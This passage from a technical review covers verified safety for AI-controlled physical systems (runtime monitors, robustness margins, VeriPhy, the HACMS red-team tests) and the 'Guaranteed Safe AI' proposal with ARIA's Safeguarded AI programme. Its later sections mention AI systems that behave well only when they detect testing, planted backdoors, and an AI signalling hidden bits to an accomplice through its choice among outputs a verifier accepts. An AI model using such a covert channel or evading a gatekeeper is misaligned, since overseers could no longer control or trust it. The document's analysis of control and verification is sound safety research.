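3. raises a warning if they do not.

A check may take up to ε to return a result, and the next check may take another ε. If the second check gives a warning, the first still covers a further period of h, during which the fail-safe can act. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if the region contains all reachable states and every check finishes within ε.

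To save computation with ReLU networks, the monitor checks the certificate only if the region contains an unsafe state. It then searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point on the boundary of the certified set. Starting from the linear piece of the network that contains this point, it checks neighbouring pieces one at a time, each differing from the previous one in the activation of a single unit. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor skips the certificate check, so an all-clear means only that the plant cannot reach an unsafe state within the lookahead.

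The case study simulates one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and control inputs every 0.1 seconds. Full verification took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 units, it had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, well within the 0.1 seconds available, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time.

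For the network that could not be fully verified, the monitor found violated conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 40 steps and in at least 164 with a lookahead of 200. The satellite might still have stayed in the safe region in those runs, because the policy might never have gone near the faulty part of the certificate. A longer lookahead gives the fail-safe more time to act, but the 200-step lookahead would have interrupted about half of the runs.

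Full verification shows before deployment that the certificate holds everywhere, while the monitor's guarantee covers only the next few moments of the current run. After a warning, safety depends on the fail-safe, which needs its own proof. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may not act in time if the plant is already close to the boundary when the warning comes.

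## Assumptions that connect the proof to the physical system

Every guarantee described so far, including those that use filters, monitors and fallback controllers, depends on assumptions about the plant model, the measured state and the computer, which must carry out the right instructions on time. If one of these assumptions is false, the guarantee can fail on the physical system even if the proof contains no error.

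| Link | How it breaks | How to bound or monitor it | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | wrong mass, worn parts, missing terms | an interval for each coefficient; comparing predicted and measured motion | that the intervals are wide enough |
| Disturbance | a gust above the assumed limit | recorded extremes plus a margin | that the future resembles the recordings |
| State estimate | noise, bias, an obstacle the sensor misses | an error bound; a second sensor of another type | the bound in conditions nobody tested |
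| Timing | late samples, old messages | worst-case running times; timestamps and deadline alarms | delays outside the analysed parts |
| Actuators | wear, lag, sudden failure | a lower limit in the proof; comparing command and response | that the actuator works when needed |
| Arithmetic | rounding, overflow | intervals that contain the exact result | that the sensor's numbers are right |
| Compiled code | bugs in the compiler or operating system | verified compilers and kernels | the processor |
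| Specification | a formula that allows unwanted behaviour | review; attacks by an independent team | that the formula matches the intention |

### Wrong dynamics

Suppose the fast unit of the small plant really grows by a factor of 1.3 per tick, not 1.2. The store and the disturbance together still shift it by at most 0.1. At x₂ = 1, full braking can then lead to

1.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The controller applies the strongest input it has, and the unit still leaves the safe set. For a growth factor a and a shift of up to s, the earlier formula for the largest set that an actuator with limit U can hold becomes

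|x₂| ≤ (U − s)/(a − 1).

With a = 1.3, this is |x₂| ≤ 0.67. A run that starts at 0.7 looks safe according to the old proof but can pass 1 at the ninth tick.

A monitor can compare each measured state with the range the model allows, but the allowance for disturbances can hide a model error. At x₂ = 0.7 with full braking, the model allows a next state between 0.44 and 0.64, while the real unit lands between 0.51 and 0.71. Most of these outcomes fall within the model's range, so the monitor may need many ticks to detect the error. At x₂ = 1, it may raise the alarm only when the unit is already outside its limits.

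Monitors can also measure a controller's performance. In a test on a wheeled robot in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025), a neural controller's tracking error exceeded its limit after about 80 seconds, and the system switched to a controller with a stability guarantee. Such a switch helps only if the second controller's proof still holds under the conditions that triggered the switch.

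### Robust margins and their price

The usual protection against wrong numbers is to prove the result for a plant worse than expected. The formula above gives the resulting penalty for the fast unit.

| Margin in the proof | Largest set that a controller can hold |
|---|---|
| none | \|x₂\| ≤ 1 |
| actuator 10 per cent weaker | \|x₂\| ≤ 0.85 |
| shift of up to 0.15 | \|x₂\| ≤ 0.75 |
| growth of up to 1.3 | \|x₂\| ≤ 0.67 |
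| all three | \|x₂\| ≤ 0.40 |

Together the margins remove 60 per cent of the operating range, although each looks modest. Adding the growth error to the disturbance as a constant 0.1, as the indirect route from data does, shrinks the set to 0.5, compared with 0.67 when using the larger growth factor.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) indicates how much mathematical certification can shrink the operating region in larger systems. Its statistically verified regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If both figures are ratios of volumes, in the usual four and twelve state variables, each corresponds to a factor of about 1.57 along every axis, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has more dimensions. The larger regions have only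 a statistical guarantee.

Tests on two robots illustrate the use of margins for model errors and disturbances. The humanoid robot TOCABI weighed 102 kg, but its model assumed 96 kg. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) used this robot to test a filter that tolerates bounded errors, during one-legged balancing and remote-controlled movements. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) included disturbances in the design of a learned filter for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. With this filter, the robot jumped a 25-centimetre gap in hardware, as it had in simulation. The evidence for the filter comes from 1,000 simulated episodes for each method and the hardware runs rather than from a proof.

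In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a ground robot with a learned barrier-function filter drove among random obstacles in ten runs. Because of model mismatch and measurement noise, the barrier function's value occasionally fell slightly below zero, the edge of the predicted safe set. A small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which reports on the same filter, states that no invariance guarantee applies while the value is negative. At those times the robot relied on the buffer and on the filter's ability to recover.

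### Wrong state

Now let the model be right and the sensor wrong. The unit is at x₂ = 1, but the sensor reads 0.95. The filter from the previous section permits any input up to 0.9 − 1.2 × 0.95 = −0.24, and the next state can reach

1.2 − 0.24 + 0.1 = 1.06.

The actuator had enough strength to prevent this, but the filter didn't ask for it.

If the engineer knows that the error is at most 0.05, the filter can account for every state consistent with the reading, as the grid-based controller did earlier. At 0.95 it then applies −0.3. The permitted input is up to 0.12 lower than with an exact sensor, which restricts the policy, but the safe set keeps its full size. The filter has no permitted input only when the error bound exceeds 0.75, because a single reading can then come from states so far apart that no input keeps them all safe.

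So this unit tolerates a large known sensor error better than a small error in its growth factor. Other plants tolerate sensor error less well. Measurement-robust control barrier functions build the same kind of check into the barrier condition, but Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) note in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that such a function may not exist if the error bound is too large.

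### When the state comes from a camera

For AI-driven systems, the assumption that the state is known is probably the hardest to justify. An engineer can often derive an error limit for a wheel encoder from its construction, but a camera delivers millions of pixel values that a neural network has to turn into a position. Nobody can specify the set of all images that a camera may capture of a runway in rain, at dusk or with worn paint, so a proof cannot make a claim about every possible image. The network's errors also tend to persist, because a misleading stripe on the ground can cause an error in one frame after another.

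Lin and colleagues verified a controller for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing. Standard reachability analysis assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller first. They can then include the camera, network and controller in the closed loop and treat the perception error as another disturbance.

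The error bounds come from a test set of simulated images. When the bounds contain 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting point, whatever errors occur within them. When they contain 99.7 per cent, the aircraft can leave the runway with the original controller, but not with one that has different gains.

The error falls outside the bounds for the remaining 0.32 per cent of images. A 20-second run at ten images a second uses 200 images, so if the errors were independent, about 47 per cent of runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. A single large error need not push the aircraft off the runway, but the theorem no longer covers that run. The images also came from a simulator, so the bounds for a real runway are unknown.

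The same method can handle errors that grow. In a second simulated study, the error in a lunar rover's position estimate grows by up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis while the headlights are off. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state and derived a rule for switching on the lights. Random simulation was a poor substitute for this calculation because, with 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, it missed many states from which a collision was possible.

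*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) keeps the camera out of the safety proof. A large model interprets the images and the task, then passes a bounded summary to a small safety module. This module also reads dedicated safety sensors and chooses the final action, so it is the only part that needs formal verification. The approach works for requirements that can be stated in terms of those sensors' readings, such as avoiding collisions or staying inside a workspace. A rule that treats a child differently from a cardboard box would make the proof depend on the camera again, because a distance sensor cannot distinguish the two.

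### Delays and different clocks

Suppose the fast unit rests at x₂ = 0.9 with an input of −0.18, and each new input reaches the actuator one tick late. The worst shift raises x₂ to 1.0. The actuator still applies the −0.18 that the filter computed for 0.9, so another worst shift can raise x₂ to 1.12.

The filter can instead predict the state at which its input will take effect. After one tick the prediction is off by at most 0.1, so the delay can be treated as a bounded state error. Longer delays make the prediction worse. With a delay of six ticks, an input can first influence the state seven ticks after the measurement. By then disturbances can have spread the state over ±1.29, a range too wide for any controller to keep within the safe set.

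*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prediction for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its Simplex-type filter takes its invariant set from a verified neural certificate, and its backup controller steers toward the middle of the free corridor. Simulated tests included a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, errors in the perceived corridor and heading disturbances. The car collided in all five runs without the filter and completed all five with it.

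The backup controller alone collided in four of the five runs, although the theorem guarantees safety from every state in the certified set. In those runs, either the car was outside that set or an assumption had failed. The theorem assumes that the learned model of the car under the backup controller is exact, and the verified model also keeps the corridor's width constant. The system brakes when the predicted state leaves the certified set, but the proof does not cover this braking. The certificate alone therefore cannot explain the filtered car's success. Clement and colleagues also drove the physical car on a previously unseen track, where it passed six obstacles. They suggest adding a Lipschitz margin to cover the learned model's error, but the published guarantee does not include one.

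Components with different clocks add delays. If a planner updates every 0.5 seconds, its message takes up to 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the receiving controller checks for messages every 0.02 seconds, the newest available value can be 0.62 seconds old. A vehicle at 20 m/s travels 12.4 metres in that time, and the contract between the components has to allow for it. The receiver can use timestamps to detect old data only if the clocks agree. Two clocks whose rates differ by 100 parts per million drift apart by 0.36 seconds in an hour.

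Proving stability for every delay removes the need to bound it. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) gives conditions for such a proof that cover neural controllers and every plant whose coefficients lie within given intervals. The guarantee applies only near the equilibrium. The fast unit cannot have such a certificate for delayed inputs, because its state grows without limit if the feedback arrives late enough.

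### From real numbers to machine code

Proofs use real numbers, but processors round them. Even a numerical proof can contain approximation errors. Lin and colleagues computed their aircraft result on a grid with points 22 centimetres apart across the runway, and a solution on a grid is only an approximation unless someone bounds its error.

The compiler, which translates the program into machine code, is another possible source of error. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) recount how John Regehr and his colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. These bugs were in an unverified front end and in the model of the hardware, both of which the proof relied on being correct. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in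 the verified middle part of the compiler.

VeriPhy, the tool chain that extends dL proofs to machine code, covers arithmetic and compilation and also checks the physics at run time. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested it on a small robot that must not hit an obstacle. In the model, the robot is at distance d from the obstacle and drives at speed v ≤ V. Its controller acts at least once every ε seconds and may let the robot keep driving only if d ≥ εV. Otherwise it must stop the robot.

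1. KeYmaera X proves that this model is safe.
2. VeriPhy uses the proof to build a program around an unverified controller. A controller monitor accepts a proposed speed if it is zero, or if d ≥ εV and the speed is within its limits. Otherwise the robot stops. After each cycle, a plant monitor checks that the elapsed time t is at most ε and the measured distance is at least v(ε − t).
3. VeriPhy replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers that contain the exact values. The verified compiler CakeML then produces the machine code.

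If an interval is too wide to determine whether a proposed speed is acceptable, the robot stops. The plant monitor tests only the inequality required for safety, not whether the robot follows its predicted path exactly, so small deviations don't cause alarms. But if the plant monitor fails, the program leaves the control loop, and any recovery after that is a best effort without a guarantee.

The real robot had a top speed of 25 cm/s and needed 180 to 220 milliseconds per cycle, so it had to stop once the measured distance fell below 5.5 centimetres. The team also gave it a faulty controller that accelerated near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 centimetres, and the robot stopped at about 2.6.

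These margins are small compared with the errors outside the proof. The theorem for the compiled program assumes exact sensor readings, but the distance sensor was off by up to 3 centimetres and detected obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time. The robot also rolled about 2.5 centimetres after a stop command, whereas in the model it stops instantly. The team allowed for this by adjusting the measured distance. Bohrer and colleagues note that intervals could in principle represent sensor errors too.

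The chain also relies on unproved software: the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in total), a hand-written parser, and solvers for real arithmetic. It assumes that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the memory of the program that supervises it.

### Interactions missing from the model

Small-gain tests and contracts account only for the couplings someone has written down. Unlike components can also affect each other through a shared power supply, heat, vibration or radio interference. Suppose a position sensor freezes when the brakes, the heater and the radio all draw full power at once. If each independently draws full power 1 per cent of the time, the sensor freezes at one tick in a million. At ten ticks a second, a day of testing one vehicle has a 42 per cent chance of missing the fault, while a fleet of 100 vehicles encounters it about every 17 minutes.

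The three may not be independent either. An emergency could trigger full braking and heavy radio traffic together, so the sensor might freeze when the controller needs it most. A plant monitor that reads the same sensor might raise no alarm, because the frozen reading would make the vehicle appear motionless. A second sensor with its own power supply would help in this case, but nobody can prove that a list of possible interactions is complete.

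### The HACMS vehicles

The US research agency DARPA ran the most prominent test of verified vehicle software, a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), from 2012 to 2017. Its aircraft were a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Fisher and colleagues report that a red team of professional attackers had the source code and six weeks for each assessment. The programme considered only remote attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

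At the start, the red team could take over the quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software and proved, among other things, that it discards every malformed or unauthenticated message. The next six-week attack failed. In the second phase, the red team received full administrator rights on the part of the onboard computer that ran an unverified camera application. The attackers destroyed that application during a flight but could not get past seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof. The flight controls kept working. On the Little Bird, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

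These proofs dealt mainly with memory, messages and the separation of programs, and much less with how the vehicles move. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (August 2017) quoted Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, one of the companies involved, as saying the team had "proofs of correctness" showing that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), came out a month later. It credits the programme with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but also lists vulnerabilities that remained at the end.

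One aircraft violated its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay within. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the design used a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Draper Laboratory classes both as specification weaknesses, though the second is also a model mismatch. A vehicle that brakes at only 3 m/s² instead of an assumed 5 needs two-thirds more distance to stop, according to the braking formula from the dL proofs. Verifying the code would not fix this error, because the code would correctly implement the wrong calculation.

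The red team also found communication weaknesses, many in areas the programme had excluded from the start. It reports that non-experts misused the verification tools because it was not always clear which uses the proofs covered. Such users can believe they have a guarantee that nobody has proved, and end up with an insecure system.

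## The proposal to bound AI systems by verified models

The guarantees described so far concern a plant that somebody has chosen and modelled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of guarantee for advanced AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Alessandro Abate, whose neural proofs appeared earlier. The AI's output needs a proof before it can affect the world, but the proposal does not restrict how the AI computes that output or require its reasoning to be transparent.

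### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the limits of testing. Testers can miss a serious failure, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only there. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a dangerous system needs a quantified argument for its safety, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. They require four things:

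1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect everything relevant to safety. Where knowledge runs out, it should allow too many outcomes rather than too few.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally as a limit on risk that society has agreed on.
3. A verifier establishes that the AI system, or a single output, satisfies the specification in the world model.
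4. Only outputs that pass take effect. A monitor compares the world with the model at run time, and a backup takes over if they diverge.

If all four hold, the proof does not depend on what happens inside the AI, for the same reason that the proof for a safety filter does not depend on the policy. The world model corresponds to the function f and the disturbance set D, and the verifier corresponds to the program that checks a certificate.

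Dalrymple and colleagues would model the world rather than the AI because an environment may be easier to describe than a policy that does well in it. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a strong chess program. Chess is a favourable example, however, because its rules are completely known.

The verifier requirement is looser than it looks, because the paper's definition allows a guarantee that becomes correct only as computing time grows without limit. Such a guarantee gives no bound after a day or a year of computing unless its rate of convergence is also known. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, strong guarantees start at level 8, where this rate is known.

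### What verified control already supplies

| Premise | Narrow plant | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The world model covers all relevant effects | equations and disturbance limits exist, but the evidence for them is measurement | no sound model of people, markets or open networks |
| The specification captures what is acceptable | routine for collisions and safe regions, though errors occur | no agreed formula for harm |
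| The verifier gives a sound bound | achieved for small plants and some large ones with special structure | nothing to verify against until the model and specification exist |
| Only approved outputs take effect | achieved by safety filters and Simplex designs | every channel to the outside must pass through the check |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and expect hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and nobody has such a proof for the trains and robots in the earlier sections. Experts can audit the equations of these plants, which corresponds to level 3.

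The paper offers a way to include model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 37 per cent.

Finding a valid ε is harder. Engineers can use records to estimate how often gusts exceed a limit. But an AI's choice of outputs also determines which parts of the model matter, and an AI that optimises hard may settle on outputs for which the model is wrong, as a policy behind a filter can. The value of ε would have to hold for the worst output the AI might choose, and records of past behaviour cannot establish that.

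### The gatekeeper plan and its revision

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. Its original plan centred on a gatekeeper, an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check other AI agents in areas such as transport and energy. *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren*, a 2024 article in the German magazine t3n, called gatekeepers purely hypothetical at that point and noted that formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

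Some teams were to build the language and software for models, specifications and proofs. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would prepare applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported nine application teams.

ARIA opened the main call for the machine-learning organisation in June 2025 and cancelled it in November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he would more likely than not have selected no team. Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's money.

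Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, now directs the programme and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling. The 2024 thesis also aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international consensus has become "less likely" and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. HACMS is the precedent for this work, and Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million cybersecurity call, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each defending team.

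These changes make the programme a narrower test of guaranteed safe AI. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make verified software affordable, but not that a gatekeeper can bound an AI agent in the physical world. The thesis still lists physical control as a later application, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup covered by one certificate. The changes do not refute the original idea, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning call before any team had begun the main work.

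### One language for unlike components

The theory part of the programme addresses heterogeneous systems directly. Hybrid automata, Markov decision processes and neural networks each have their own notation and tools, and an engineer who combines them must translate between them. Ammann wants a single underlying language that can express them all:

- States may be discrete or continuous, and may even have infinitely many dimensions. The only restriction is that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. Ordinary n-dimensional space satisfies this, since closed balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on cover it.
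- Dynamics may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic. Uncertainty may come with probabilities or, as with the disturbance set D, only with limits.
- A neural network is one more continuous function. The language should also expose its internal structure, so that storage and analysis can exploit it.
- Specifications may limit the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. For a power grid, doing nothing might mean a blackout, so this baseline needs as much scrutiny as the limit.

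The accompanying software would store models with their certificates, such as barrier functions and proofs from SMT solvers, and would accept a theorem only if it came with a proof. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which SQL databases are based on.

Any benefit from a common language would have to come from composition. If one theorem covers connections between components of every kind, engineers do not need to prove a new one for each pairing, such as a battery model with a neural controller. The underlying problems would be no easier. Synthesis for linear hybrid automata remains undecidable in any language that can express them, and a ten-dimensional grid still has 10¹³ cells.

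ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Those closest to control include Abate's on certifying AI agents, Radu Calinescu's on stochastic modelling and synthesis, and Mirco Giacobbe's on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers also each lead a project. Their paper on composing Lyapunov functions, described earlier, is on the thesis's reading list. The list also includes papers from 2021 and 2023 on neural certificates by Abate's and Žikelić's groups, which are foundations of the programme and not results of it.

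### People and open environments

In an undated talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticizes the world model on the grounds that reality is complicated and partly unknown. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans. He thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

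One reply to this kind of objection reduces what the machine has to prove. In a comment on Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro writes that the machine would only compare each order with a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. This seems feasible, but it relies on the board's biological judgement rather than on a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues had described a stronger check, in which an agent verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit.

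Ammann replies that a program could screen a virus without simulating a whole body. It could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. But the check does not cover toxins, which the 2024 paper's specification includes, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

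Human behaviour poses a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and interpretable. They would instead allow each person a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them. This can work for physical movement. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 12 metres to stop, and a pedestrian may step out at any moment at up to 2 m/s. The car can stop in time if it is more than 12 metres away, and otherwise it passes within 0.87 seconds, in which the pedestrian covers at most 1.7 metres. If we ignore reaction time and the car's length, the car can safely keep its speed past anyone more than 1.7 metres from its path but has to slow down for anyone closer.

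No comparable limit applies to what people may do after reading a message. If the model allows every reaction, no message passes the check, so the model must exclude some reactions, and someone must justify the exclusions. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. According to the essay, the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, but it suits problems in which individuals' actions average out.

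Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI is dangerous at all, adequate models must be possible, because a dangerous AI would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. But the verifier's task is harder than the AI's, because the AI needs only one plan that works, perhaps after several attempts, while the verifier has to exclude every harmful plan. Whatever the AI uses to predict the world may also be as hard for people to read as the rest of its network.

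### Harm that resists specification

Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing specifications is routine in automated controller design, but not for open-ended AI. People disagree about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for the substitute. A more capable AI is better at finding outputs that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose, so the specification has to become more accurate as capability grows.

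Ammann replies that the specification need not contain everything people value. It can exclude certain regions of the state space, or only require that a backup controller can still recover. The backup requirement works for a drone that can land, but not for a message that someone has already read. Ammann also argues that regulators and the public can inspect and dispute a written specification, which is harder when a developer only trains an AI to follow general principles. The 2026 thesis adds research on how affected groups could agree on acceptable risks.

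A specification can also allow an AI to send hidden messages. Suppose an AI proposes a daily schedule for a power grid and 1,024 schedules satisfy the specification. Its choice among them can convey ten bits to an accomplice. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker version of the requirement limits how much choice the AI has.

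This conflicts with a safety filter's usual aim of leaving the policy as much freedom as possible. A filter that permits eight inputs at every tick lets a policy convey three bits per tick, or 30 bits per second at ten ticks per second. Whether that matters depends on who can observe the plant.

### What a proof about a model is worth

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather study the threats directly. He adds that the weights of even a small language model are far too numerous for formal verification. Ammann largely agrees about the weights but answers that the proofs would not concern them, because the gatekeeper checks outputs against a world model.

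Ammann answers the main objection by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That makes errors easier to find, but it does not show that the assumptions hold. In a comment on the essay, someone who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring is useful when a guarantee is conditional. VeriPhy's robot, for example, uses a monitor to check the conditions of its proof. The word "guaranteed" makes this misunderstanding likely, and another commenter, who works on the approach, thinks it could be a misnomer. Martinez Suñe similarly points out that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification may contain probabilities.

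A user must also know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Ammann's essay proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware for this purpose. The 2026 thesis still lists this problem as open, along with how to publish a checkable proof without revealing trade secrets.

### Competition from unverified systems

Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also argues that restricting AI to the role of a tool would not last, because anyone can add a loop that passes the tool's advice to a robot.

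In the comments on the essay, Omohundro answers that a gatekeeper does not replace machine learning. The AI supplies a solution and a proof, and checking the proof takes little effort. However, most of the effort goes into building the model and finding the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect reuse to reduce this effort, since a new AI system could be checked against the same specification with the same verifier. The proof that covers many temperature controllers shows that this can happen within one family of plants, but its equations do not help with an aircraft.

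A developer who skips verification still saves time and money. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, as medicines must. Such a law would remove the advantage only where it applied, so Ammann's doubts about international consensus weaken this solution. The proponents' remaining hope is that AI will make models and proofs cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily.

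### The evidence for bounding an AI that controls a defined plant

This is the best-supported version of the proposal. Safety filters, verified backups and certificates already bound neural controllers under stated assumptions. The open questions are whether the assumptions are true and how large a plant the methods can handle.

The University of Oxford describes SAGEflex, an ARIA-funded project in which many learning agents would coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on power grids. The university says that grid operators have not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. The project plans to develop specifications, test problems and software for millions of devices. By comparison, the largest certified networks in the earlier sections had thousands of components or state variables and relied on monotonicity or weak coupling.

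Coordination can also invalidate the averaging that a grid model relies on. Suppose a million chargers each draw 7 kW when on, and each is independently on a tenth of the time. Their total draw is about 700 MW and almost never differs from that by more than 10 MW. If an AI sends them all the same signal, the total can reach 7,000 MW. A sound model must therefore include the correlations that the AI creates.

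### The evidence for bounding a general agent

Nobody has demonstrated this approach, and the case for it consists of arguments and plans. Ammann's claim is also more limited than "guaranteed safe AI" suggests. Ammann proposes to contain systems that are too dangerous for direct contact with people but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics, without trying to change the systems' goals.

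Ammann hopes to achieve wide coverage with many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification. This is plausible for separate tasks, but individual guarantees do not automatically combine. An agent allowed to trade electricity, place orders and schedule repairs could satisfy the specification for each task and still cause harm through the combined effects of its actions. Ruling this out would require contracts between the applications and a model of how they interact, which brings back the problem of modelling an open world.

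Narrow barriers can still be useful without such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These barriers limit what an agent can reach, but not the effects of the actions still open to it.

### The evidence for using AI to write proofs

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Google DeepMind had used AI agents to prove security properties of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean, a proof language, about the protocol's mathematics. Another 5.3 million lines connect this reasoning to the compiled program. The work took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind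 used AI to test Signal's encryption*, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that the verified compiler CompCert took six years.

Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete, while The Indian Express says it covers parts of the protocol. The latter also quotes DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri, who sees "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software. A Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026) says human experts reviewed every specification. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved the altered versions insecure.

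Software suits this method unusually well because a processor's documentation defines what each instruction should do. The agents could translate these definitions into Lean and reason from them. A physical plant has no such documentation. Language models already find certificates for small plants when someone supplies the equations, but Lean's checker cannot verify that the equations describe the plant.

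AI help with proofs needs less trust than AI help with models, because a checker rejects a false proof, but a valid proof can rest on a model that omits a dangerous effect. For this reason, Ammann's essay argues against fully automating modelling and calls for people to audit the result. The 2026 thesis predicts that trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. It leaves open how much AI help people can safely accept, because that depends on whether frontier models remain steerable through 2030.
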